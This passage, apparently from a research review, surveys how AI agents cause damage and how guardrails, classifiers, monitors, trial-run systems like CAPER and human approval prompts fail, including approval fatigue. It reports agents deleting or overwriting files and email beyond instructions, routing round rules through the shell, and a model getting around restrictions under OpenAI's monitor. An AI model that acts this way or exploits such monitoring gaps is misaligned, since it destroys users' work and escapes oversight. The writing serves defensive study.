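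The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the remaining 290 reports, they classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of an attack and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand to develop their categories, used an agent to label all 290, and then reviewed its output and refined the definitions. The harness contributed to the problem in 218 reports, the model in 168 and the user's review in 105. These counts overlap because a report could have several causes.

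Guardrails failed in 147 reports. In 77 of these, the harness applied a rule to its built-in tools but not to the shell, so the agent could use the shell to read, write or delete what the rule was meant to protect. In an audit, this appears as two ways to produce the same effect, only one of which the rule restricts.

In 52 reports, the harness did check the shell command but judged it by its text rather than its effect. Many different commands can have the same effect, so a list of forbidden ones is never complete. A command's effect can also depend on its options and the machine it runs on, so a list of safe commands can be wrong. Anthropic says that a deny rule for a shell command in its own product covers the form that Claude usually writes, and warns users not to treat the rule as a security boundary around the program.

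Another 41 reports involved sandboxes that were poorly suited to the work. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate tasks such as running tests, so users switched them off. Others stayed on but left valuable files inside the boundary, where the agent could still damage them.

The remaining 130 reports of harness failures came from policies fixed in advance. Some policies were too loose to stop the agent from doing harm, and others were so strict that they got in the way until users removed them. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

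Zhong and colleagues studied the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks. Where they could tell what the agent had harmed, 42% of cases involved something outside the project, which leaves 58% inside it. Overwriting files was the most common type of damage, at 44%, followed by deletion at 39% and leaked secrets at 17%. An exemption for writes inside the project therefore covers both the most common type of damage and its most common location. Staying inside the project is weak evidence that an action is safe, but these figures don't show that project edits are riskier than other actions, because agents also do most of their ordinary work there.

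The counts can't show how often guardrails fail, because a gate that stops an action usually leaves nothing to report.

Checking an action's effect would avoid the problem of listing commands. YoloFS, the researchers' experimental file system, applies the same rules to a file whichever command or tool the agent uses, including the shell and the editing tool. However, it protects only files and can't control an email account or a remote database.

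### When the model decides whether to ask

An agent that works through a screen can cause almost any effect with a click, which makes the audit harder. A harness could require approval for every click, but a form with twenty fields would produce dozens of prompts, nearly all pointless. Developers can instead train the model to ask for approval before important actions, such as sending a message or paying for an order.

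The harness can't tell from a click alone what the click will do, so this kind of gate covers only the actions that the model declares. The gate's coverage is the share of harmful actions that the model both recognises and reports. The mistake that leads to a harmful action may also stop the model from asking for approval, as when an agent mistakes a shared database for a test copy.

The public reports suggest that agents often fail to notice the harm they cause. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. These agents worked with files rather than screens, and noticing harm afterwards is different from predicting it. But an agent that doesn't notice damage it has already done is unlikely to have flagged the action in advance.

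Developers sometimes publish a confirmation rate, the share of actions needing confirmation that the model asked about first. OpenAI reported an average of 92% for Operator, a browser agent it released in January 2025. At that rate, an agent would take about four of every 50 actions that need confirmation without asking. Operator's model is now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents. Any confirmation rate is also weaker evidence about actions whose danger nobody anticipated, because evaluators choose situations that they know call for a question, such as a purchase or an email.

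A model can also lose the instruction to ask. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how this happened when she let the open-source agent OpenClaw sort her email. She had told it to suggest what to delete or archive and to wait for her approval. By her account, this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness condensed the conversation to make room and dropped the instruction in the process. The agent began deleting her email, and she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

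This is one person's account of one session, but the 28 reports of lost instructions that Zhong and colleagues found describe the same mechanism. Any agent has this weakness if the only safeguard is that the agent itself asks for approval, whether it clicks buttons or calls an email service directly.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier treats an instruction such as "don't push" in the conversation as a reason to block a push. The classifier looks for the instruction in the conversation each time, so Anthropic warns that condensing the conversation can remove this protection, and recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

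The classifier can also review browser actions for which the model never requests approval. By default, it blocks those that could send page content or login details to another site. However, the requests that Claude Code itself sends omit the results of earlier tool calls, including what the agent read on the page. The classifier may therefore receive a proposed click without information about what the button does.

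For an inbox, controls on the connected service are more dependable. The maker of a connector can mark its delete function as needing a person's approval, and Claude Code then prompts the user in auto mode even if an allow rule matches. A user can also give the agent an account that can read and label messages but can't delete them. Both protections still apply after the harness condenses the conversation, but the agent can bypass them if it can reach the mailbox through a browser that is already logged in.

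## Comparing what the prompt shows with what the action does

A reviewer may approve a harmful action because they can't tell from the prompt what it will do. The prompt for a shell command shows the command's text, but the harm may come from a file the command runs or from something the agent did ten steps earlier. Paying closer attention doesn't help a reviewer who lacks that information.

### From a build command to the files it changes

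Suppose an agent working on a small website asks to run `npm run build`. According to npm's *scripts* documentation, npm looks up the name `build` in the project's `package.json` file and runs the command listed there. If the file also has entries called `prebuild` and `postbuild`, npm runs those before and after. In this imaginary project, one approval starts three commands:

| Entry in `package.json` | Command | What it does to the files |
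|---|---|---|
| `prebuild` | `node scripts/stamp.js` | Writes today's date into `src/version.ts` |
| `build` | `tsc` (the TypeScript compiler) | Creates `app.js` and `version.js` in the `dist` folder |
| `postbuild` | `cp -r images dist/` | Copies the images into `dist` |

All of this is harmless, but the build changes a source file, and the user couldn't tell that from the prompt. To predict it, the user would have to open `package.json`, find the name of the stamping script and read that script. The output folder depends on another file, the compiler's settings.

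The same command can do very different things in different projects. *Shall We Approve?* compares two workspaces in which the agent asks to run `make clean && make`, a common way to rebuild a program from scratch. In one, the `clean` step deletes only old build output, while in the other it deletes the source code and the repository's history. A reviewer who sees only the command cannot tell which it will do.

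The code that runs may not belong to the project. Rust's build tool, Cargo, compiles and runs a package's build script before compiling the rest of the package, as Rust's *Build Scripts* documentation explains. Zhong and colleagues point out that this script can come from a dependency, which is outside code the project relies on and the user may never have read.

Long commands cause the opposite problem. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex asked to run a command that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the replacement and searched the file for both words. Its only effect was to change "hello" to "replaced" in one place, but the user had to decode the command to find that out. Prompts that gave the user too little information contributed to 31 of the 290 damage reports Zhong and colleagues collected.

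The harness may have no record of a command's effects even after the command finishes. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) includes the instructions for a shell tool that returns a command's output but doesn't track which files the command touched, so the model has to run `git status` afterwards if it needs that information.

### Harmless steps that add up to harm

A reviewer can understand every command and still approve a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is ordinary, so the request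 is wrong only because of what the agent earlier copied into the file.

Small disclosures can also add up to more than the user agreed to. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a calendar task with a limit on total disclosure. Every action passed its own check, but the agent, using Qwen3-30B, exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task reduced this only to 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total prevented all the failures and blocked none of 120 harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model.

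Some leaks don't show up even in a complete record of one session. Suppose a user lets a scheduling assistant share which slots are free but not why the others are busy. The assistant offers slot 10 when a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 when it holds a confidential interview. Slots 10 and 11 are free in both cases, so neither offer is wrong by itself. But someone who knew the pattern could infer the interview from an offer of slot 11.

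Pandey and colleagues state the rule that this behaviour breaks as a condition on every pair of runs, t and t′:

if task(t) = task(t′) and authorised information(t) = authorised information(t′), then disclosure(t) = disclosure(t′)

A single run can't break the rule, because it always matches itself. A monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't flag any run for breaking the rule, so it misses every leak of this kind, however capable it is.

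The researchers also showed the scheduling example to nine language models, one action at a time. Eight never blocked it in 30 trials each. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, blocked it three times but also blocked a harmless version once. When the models saw both runs side by side, Llama 4 Maverick caught the leak in 17 of 30 trials and the other eight caught it every time.

It's unclear how often agents leak information this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did in 80 test episodes, so its rate on that task is below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. A user can rule out the leak by giving the assistant a calendar that shows only free and busy slots, so the reasons can't influence its offers.

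### Showing the reviewer the combined effect

To judge the request to send `report.csv`, the user needs to know what they originally allowed, what the agent is about to send and where the contents came from. Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that brings these facts together. It quotes the user's restriction word for word and shows the exact tool, file and recipient. Just above the buttons, it describes the combined effect, which is that approval would send the auditor an attachment the agent built from raw invoice rows. The user can open the recorded events behind that description. The user then decides whether the action breaks the restriction.

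The researchers tested the ledger against three other screens with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each person used one screen and answered 12 requests, half of which would have broken the user's restrictions. The chronological log contained the same facts as the ledger, so comparing the two measures the benefit of arranging the facts better.

| Screen | What it shows | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
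|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | Also the action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | Also the user's restriction and all earlier events, in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People approved 66 of 120 harmful requests with the conventional prompt, 39 with the log and 29 with the ledger. The detection rate was therefore 45.0% with the conventional prompt and 75.8% with the ledger. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. It is uncertain whether the ledger works better than the log. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the ledger reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log,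 but the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

But decisions took about twice as long with the ledger as with the conventional prompt, and people rated the work as much more demanding. They also refused more of the harmless requests, 14.2% instead of 8.3%. In ordinary work, far fewer than half of all requests are harmful, so these volunteers may have been more alert than a developer in the middle of a long session.

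The ledger didn't help when the harm depended on a connection across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the ledger and the same number with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may compress such a history too much, and that a diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better.

The volunteers saw accurate descriptions of the effects, but in real use a program has to produce them. The researchers' monitor records each tool call and tracks where files come from. When an agent writes a new file from several inputs, the file inherits the ancestry of all of them:

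ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(input k)

This rule is cautious, because it keeps an input's history even if the agent copied nothing from that input. Ancestry alone can't settle the invoice case, since the permitted totals also come from the raw rows, so the monitor also checks how the agent derived the file. It returns "violation", "allowed" or, if its record is incomplete, "unknown".

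In a test of 120 scripted violations, the monitor flagged 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It raised 5 false alarms on 120 harmless requests. Without its memory of earlier steps, it caught 16 of the 80 violations that depended on those steps, down from 69.

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In 120 runs with each of two small models as agents, blocking both violations and unknowns cut harmful effects from 52 to 6 and from 58 to 7. Each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. But these results depend on a nearly complete record. When the researchers withheld part of it, the monitor caught only 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, and with every unknown blocked, the agent could finish only 76.7% of its harmless tasks. Shell commands make a complete record hard to keep, because a command doesn't list every file it will read or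 write.

### Monitoring for a pattern of behaviour

OpenAI added a monitor that follows its long-running model's whole sequence of actions and checks for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. If the monitor finds a problem, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect the work and let the model continue if it was a false alarm.

Unlike a running total of disclosures, a monitor of this kind doesn't need a separate rule for every combination of steps. But a pattern may become clear only after several steps, and a pause can't reverse what those steps have done.

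OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved. It reported in July 2026 that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and that it judged every missed action to be low in severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but the command timed out before running.

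The account includes no detection rate or false alarm rate, though OpenAI describes the first version as deliberately conservative and has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The replays were also imperfect, because the model didn't always attempt the same action again. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access, which is encouraging, but this is the developer's own observation of restricted internal use.

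### Running the command before approving it

The most direct way to find out what a command does is to run it somewhere safe. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) describes an existing Linux tool called `try`, which runs a command on a simulated copy of the file system, lists the files the command changed, and prompts the user to choose whether to apply the changes to the real one.

Horowitz and Heer's tool, ShellVis, shows the effect of each line in a script as the user writes it. In one example, a user writes a script to sort photos into folders by year but forgets to create the folders. The move command looks right, but the simulated run shows photos being renamed to years instead of moved into folders, and the user adds the missing line before any real photo is at risk. All seven people who tried ShellVis found it helpful, but the study did not measure whether they would catch a harmful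 command that someone else had written.

*Shall We Approve?* introduces a system called CAPER that applies the same idea to agents, with a language model as the reviewer. It handles each shell command in five steps:

1. CAPER saves a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment that holds the project and has no network access.
2. It runs the command there once, records what the command asks the operating system to do and holds back the output.
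3. It compares the files before and after, and writes a short effects report.
4. The reviewing model reads the user's task, the earlier conversation, the command and the report, then allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows the command, CAPER keeps the changed state and gives the agent the output. If the model blocks it, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The full record of system activity is too long to be useful, since most of it is routine activity such as loading programs. The report keeps lasting file changes, attempts to connect to the network, output, and reads of credentials. For small text files, it shows the changed lines. It also lists which files a process read before it produced output or tried to connect, and gives the number of events omitted. The median report is 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the full record.

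The researchers tested CAPER on 102 dangerous tasks, each of which asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so a reviewer who judges only the request and command has no reason to treat the two differently. The table compares CAPER with the five existing systems that can block a command.

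| System | Harmful commands blocked | Safe twins blocked | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE (rules, with a model for unclear cases) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 69.6% |
| TS-Guard (safety model) | 8.8% | 8.8% | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (safety model) | 14.7% | 15.7% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3Guard (safety model) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.6% |
| Claude Code's auto mode, with GPT-5.6 Luna as classifier | 3.9% | 3.9% | 62.7% |
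| CAPER | 84.3% | 1.0% | 7.8% |

Without an approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The five existing systems blocked dangerous commands and their safe counterparts at almost the same rate, so their decisions gave almost no indication of which tool was harmful.

Making the reviewer stricter doesn't solve this. When CAPER's reviewing model had the conversation but no effects report, it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When another model read the files that the command referred to and predicted the effects, harm fell to 3.9% of tasks, below CAPER's own figure, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the twins. It let more of the harmless commands through when it had a report of their observed effects.

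The report still needs a capable reviewing model. With a weaker one, the report cut blocked twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

CAPER's advantage was smaller on *SABER* (2026), a coding benchmark that other researchers built. Its tasks cover a wider range of harms, such as leaked credentials and weakened security settings. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with CAPER, 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. With CAPER inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier, so that both systems had the same agent, harm occurred in 10.0% of tasks.

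CAPER also reduced the share of *SABER* tasks that the agent completed safely, from 57.4% with no approval step to 48.6%. It blocked at least one command in 78.8% of tasks. Many of those blocks may have been correct, since the tasks are designed to lead the agent into harmful actions, but the researchers measured false blocks only on the twins.

### Two cases, and the delay

In one dangerous task, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a compiled program called `./tool`. Auto mode allowed the command, and the program replaced the source file `src/app.js` with a comment. CAPER's report showed the original line disappearing and the file shrinking from 29 to 11 bytes. The reviewer blocked the command because deployment didn't require a change to the source. The agent then read the deployment script and copied the files itself, which completed the task without damage.

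In the other case, the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, but the command also deleted three tables. CAPER's report didn't name them, but it showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the reviewer inferred that data might be lost. After the block, the agent made a backup and ran only the migration script. The inference was correct, but a legitimate cleanup can also shrink a database, so a change in size is weaker evidence than the changed lines of a text file.

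The median approval on *SABER* took 3.2 seconds. Nearly all of that was the reviewing model's time, since the same model took 3.3 seconds without a report. The snapshot and tracing added about half a second when the reviewer allowed a command and 1.5 seconds when it blocked one. An agent that issues hundreds of commands would spend many minutes waiting, but the user could do something else meanwhile.

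### What a trial run can't show

Restoring a snapshot reverses only changes inside the container. If a command deletes a record on a remote server or sends an email, that has already happened by the time anyone reviews it. CAPER avoids this by cutting off the network, so its report can show that a command tried to contact a server but not what the server would have done. The researchers suggest sending the traffic to a stand-in that records each request and returns a placeholder response. The reviewer could then see the attempted deletion, though not how many records it would have removed or what else depended on them.

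Cutting off the network can also change what the command does, because a program that fails to connect may stop before it reaches the harmful step. Even with a connection, a single run shows only what the command did that time. A cleanup script that deletes files older than 30 days may delete nothing today and many files next month. This matters most for anything the agent schedules to run later, because the trial run may show only the new schedule entry. CAPER tells its reviewer to look for such delayed effects, but the reviewer has to work out the consequences by reading.

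CAPER runs only shell commands in advance. An edit made with a built-in tool already shows the change, and the harness decides whether to allow it. If the agent edits a build script, CAPER observes the effect only when a later command runs the script. If the edit itself does harm, for instance by overwriting a settings file, CAPER never reviews it.

A trial run also only partly solves the problem of chains. CAPER's reviewer receives the earlier conversation, so it may detect that a file came from restricted data. But the effects report covers one command, and the researchers acknowledge that harm spread over several ordinary-looking commands could get through. Neither benchmark deliberately tested this. The invoice example would also be difficult for CAPER because the final step sends a file to an approved person, and the trial run would show exactly that.

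## Measuring how well people review prompts

An accurate approval prompt is useful only if the person reads it and refuses when they should. Many products rely on people to do this. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products ask a person to approve individual actions.

The approval rate, the share of prompts that people accept, is the easiest measure of these reviews to collect. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts, and by August it reported 97%. Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, which may well be true, but the approval rate can't show whether they do.

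### What an approval rate leaves out

Suppose that 2 out of 1,000 prompts are for harmful actions. The figure is invented because the real share is unknown and probably differs a lot between users. The table shows how four imaginary people might answer the 1,000 prompts.

| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused (of 2) | Harmless requests refused (of 998) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 2 | 0 | 99.8% |
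| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Catches all the harm but is fussy | 2 | 28 | 97% |
| Is just as fussy and misses all the harm | 0 | 30 | 97% |

The last two people have the same approval rate, although one stops every harmful action and the other stops none. The perfect reviewer approves more than either of them.

If p is the share of prompts that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then:

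approval rate = 1 − p × d − (1 − p) × f

With p at 0.002 and f held fixed, catching every dangerous request instead of none lowers the approval rate by only 0.2 percentage points. Any other difference in the rate depends on f. People may have good reasons to reject a harmless request, such as preferring a different approach. Claude Code users, for example, reject 39% of the plans it proposes, and some may just want a better plan.

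An approval rate would be a better measure of how well people review prompts if harmful requests were common. If 5% of prompts were harmful, people who refused only 3% of prompts would have approved at least two in five of the harmful ones.

The rise from 93% to 97% doesn't show that users became less careful either, because Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at either figure, and a better model that makes fewer objectionable requests would also raise the rate. Comparisons between products have the same weakness. *Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 Android users for six weeks and found that they accepted 84% of the requests that apps made while running. Those users refused about five times as often as Claude Code users did in August, but a phone app may ask for contacts or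 a location that its user prefers to keep private.

To measure how often people catch harmful prompts, researchers need prompts they know are harmful. At a rate of 2 harmful prompts per 1,000, finding 100 in ordinary work would mean examining about 50,000 prompts and judging each one correctly. Planting harmful prompts and seeing what people do is much easier.

### A dangerous prompt planted among ordinary ones

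Anthropic measured how well people review prompts using 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic also tested whether auto mode would block the same commands.

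The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89.0%. Anthropic adds that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. Those counts are enough to work out the rest of the table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
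| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or auto mode could have stopped a command, the two together would have stopped 943 (89.6%), only 6 more than auto mode alone. The testers added so little partly because they did worst on the commands that auto mode missed. They refused 5.2% of those, compared with 14.6% of the commands it blocked. If the two sets of mistakes had been unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, instead of 6. These numbers are small, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so a few that were hard for both could account for the difference.

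Chance is unlikely to explain the low overall rate. If the testers' answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 13.6% runs from about 11.6% to 15.8%.

The figures on session length are less certain. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic gives no group sizes, but the overall rate limits how large the late group could be. Unless testers refused more than 17% at some other stage, at most about three in ten of them, or roughly 300 people, saw the dangerous command that late, so the 5% figure represents at most about 15 refusals.

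Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. People who approve everything instantly may get through more prompts than careful readers. If the position depended on how far people got, the group that saw it late would contain more hasty testers and would catch it less often, even if nobody's attention had declined. A real decline is still plausible, since repeated warnings have reduced people's attention in other settings.

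### How far the 13.6% applies

Anthropic sells the product that did better in this test, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Outside researchers have not yet repeated the study. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts its general conclusion that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe. He asks for independent confirmation only of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. The chart he reproduces from the announcement labels the participants "paid developers", but the main text calls them professional testers. The difference matters a little because someone who writes code every day may recognise a dangerous command faster.

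The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. Someone who knows that the files belong to a study may approve deleting them without much thought, but would check a command more carefully if it affected their own database. In that respect, the test probably understates how well people protect their own work.

In another respect, the study may overstate how well people review prompts. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, while an overeager agent usually proposes something that fits the task but goes slightly too far. A reviewer who misses an obvious threat is unlikely to do better with a subtle one. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful or more eager to finish. We can't tell from this study whether a developer at work would catch more or less than 13.6%.

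Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the study can't show how detection varies between people. Everybody might refuse about one such command in seven, or one person in seven might refuse them all and the others none. If an agent needed the same person to approve two dangerous commands, the chance of at least one refusal would be about 25% in the first case but still only 13.6% in the second. In the second case, an organisation could also gain a great deal by identifying its careful reviewers.

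The published results don't include the testers' false positive rate. If they refused about 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code users do, they were more than four times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as an ordinary one, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. If they refused 13% of all prompts, dangerous or not, they did hardly better than chance at telling them apart.

The study also records only the final answer, which doesn't show why a tester gave it. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) describes a response to a warning as a series of steps in which the person has to notice the warning, understand it, believe it, care about it and then act. If one step fails, the later steps don't matter. The 910 testers who approved a dangerous command may have failed at different steps. Some probably didn't read the prompt, others may have read it without understanding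 it, and a few may have understood it and seen no reason to care. A clearer prompt would help only those who read it without understanding it.

### Why other tests find higher detection rates

People did much better in two other experiments. Hossain and colleagues found that volunteers shown a conventional prompt refused 45% of harmful requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports that people who reviewed all 18 of an agent's actions blocked about 60% of the 7 that overreached.

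The experiments used different people and different kinds of harm, so the gap can't be attributed to any one cause with certainty. But in both, reviewing requests was the whole job, and a large share of the requests warranted refusal. Anthropic's testers were trying to code, and each saw one dangerous prompt among many ordinary ones. A person who has just refused two requests out of four will expect to refuse another, whereas someone who has approved forty in a row won't.

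Ordinary work is more like Anthropic's set-up in this respect, which is a reason to treat 45% and 60% as what people can do when they concentrate on review. Hossain and colleagues' sessions also lasted only about 20 minutes, so they are weak evidence of how well people review the hundredth prompt of a day.

The design of the prompt caused some of the misses in that experiment. Participants correctly answered 57.1% of the questions about what was happening when they saw the conventional prompt, compared with 81.7% when they saw the screen that explained the combined effect. Their stated confidence was also a less reliable sign of whether they were right with the conventional prompt.

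### What practitioners report about themselves

Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners. The 107 who had noticed agents asking for permission, or thought they might have, answered the questions about prompts.

| Answer | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| I read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| I focus on the command or the title | 25.2% |
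| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| I check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| I am more careful at work than on personal projects | 30.8% |

The wording is condensed, and the shares don't add up to 100% because respondents could choose several answers. Fewer than half said they read requests carefully, even though that answer reflects best on them. The researchers suspect that more respondents have become less careful than said so, because admitting it reflects badly on them.

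Answers like these are hard to interpret. On another question, 70.1% of the respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, far more than the 47.7% who said they read the requests with care. Someone who skims most prompts and stops at the alarming ones can truthfully claim the first but not the second. But people may also be describing the reviewer they would like to be. The respondents were also volunteers, reached through industry contacts, Reddit and other social networks, and people who agree to answer questions about permissions may think about them more than most developers do.

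The 18 interviews give a better idea of how attention slips. One participant worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing the same kinds of request repeatedly. Another described having three hours to deliver something, reading nothing, and only checking afterwards that the result worked. A third complained that a click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. Several paid less attention when the agent ran in a controlled environment. This may be reasonable, since a mistake there can do less damage if the environment really does contain the agent.

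Judging by their answers, respondents let routine requests through and save their attention for deletions and surprises. This is sensible when people have more prompts than time to review them, but it can miss dangerous requests that look routine. For example, the command `npm run build` looks the same whether or not the script it runs is harmful.

The plan also requires people to read enough of each prompt to know which kind it is. Three quarters of Salerno and colleagues' respondents say they check dangerous requests more carefully, yet 86% of the testers approved Anthropic's dangerous commands. The testers were different people with less at stake, so this doesn't prove the respondents wrong about themselves, but it does suggest that intending to look closely at dangerous requests isn't enough once approving has become a habit.

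### Habituation

Psychologists call it habituation when people respond less and less to something they encounter repeatedly. It happens without people deciding to stop paying attention, as when they stop hearing a clock tick.

A three-week field experiment measured the effect on security warnings. Students downloaded and ranked Android apps on their own phones, using an app store the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. They used a quiz to make sure everyone knew the list.

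At the start, the students rejected 87% of the apps that broke these rules. By the end of the third week, the rate had dropped to 55% among students whose warning always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warning kept changing in appearance. The analysis covers 102 students and excludes 32 who dropped out early.

These students knew exactly what to look for, so a lack of understanding can't explain the decline. Learning that nothing bad happened when they installed a forbidden app may have contributed, but the students who saw the changing warnings had the same chance to learn that, and their decline was much smaller. At least part of the decline must therefore have come from seeing the same screen repeatedly.

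Each student saw fewer than five warnings per weekday, about 71 in the whole experiment, and should have refused more than a third of them. By contrast, Anthropic says that a developer using manual prompts can face dozens or hundreds of decisions a day and will approve nearly all of them. The students became more responsive again after a day or more without warnings, but a developer who sees the same dialog all day has little chance to recover this way.

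### Android's installation screens

A permission screen can fail before people tire of it. In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, after the user had pressed "Download". The user could either accept the whole list or not install the app. Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones.

In both the survey and the laboratory study, only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Of the laboratory participants, 42% didn't know that permissions existed. Each survey respondent answered three questions about what particular permissions would let an app do, and 3% got all three right.

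The laboratory study also shows why self-reports should be treated with caution. Most survey respondents said they had at some point decided against an app because of its permissions, but only 20% of the laboratory participants could give any details of such an occasion when pressed. Felt and colleagues don't conclude that the screens were useless, since that minority did notice and use them. They suggest that the few who understand permissions could protect others by mentioning problems in app reviews. In a coding session, usually only one person sees a permission prompt, so they can't rely on other users to warn them.

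Android's old permission screens appeared once per app and described what the app might do at any later time. An agent's prompt describes one action the agent is about to take, which should make it easier to judge. But both appear when the user has already decided to go ahead and sees the question as the last obstacle.

### Alarm fatigue and automation bias

Hospital monitors cause a related problem, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. Many of their alarms need no action, and staff who hear them all day may respond slowly or turn down the volume. This is partly habituation, but staff also learn, correctly, that any single alarm probably doesn't matter. Changing the sound might make them notice an alarm again, but it wouldn't give them a better reason to believe it.

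New users also learn from permission prompts that approving is the right answer. If 2 prompts in 1,000 are harmful and they occur at random, about 82% of new users will see no harmful prompt in their first 100, so they would be right to approve all of them.

When harmful actions are this rare, careful reading also takes a lot of time for each one it stops. Hossain and colleagues' participants took a median of 16.3 seconds to answer a conventional prompt. At that pace, reviewing 1,000 prompts would take around four and a half hours. With the volunteers' detection and false positive rates, the reviewer would stop about one of the two harmful actions and block about 83 harmless ones. A developer who skims instead may be making a reasonable guess that careful reading isn't worth the time. The guess is bad only when the rare harmful action is serious enough to outweigh the time saved, and developers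 can seldom tell that from the prompt.

Automation bias, or overreliance on a machine, doesn't depend on the number of prompts. A person may approve even the first request of the day because the agent has been right so far. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31.8% of respondents said they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. It's reasonable to take reliability into account, but a user whose agent is right 998 times in 1,000 gets very little practice in noticing errors.

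The wording of a prompt can add to this bias. University of Toronto's *Smartphones and privacy* describes research in which people were about half as likely to refuse a phone app's request if the app gave a reason. Some of them were probably right to agree, since the reason may have been a good one. But with a coding agent, the model that proposes a command also writes the short description beside it. Before auto mode's classifier reviews a command, Anthropic removes these descriptions and everything else the agent has written to the user, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Human reviewers still see the description and may find it easier to read than the command.

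A detection rate also leaves out people who have stopped answering prompts. In 80 of the 290 damage reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent's actions ran with automatic approval, for example because the user had chosen a mode that allows everything to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Studies of how well people answer prompts may therefore miss the people with the worst approval fatigue.

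### Warnings that people heed

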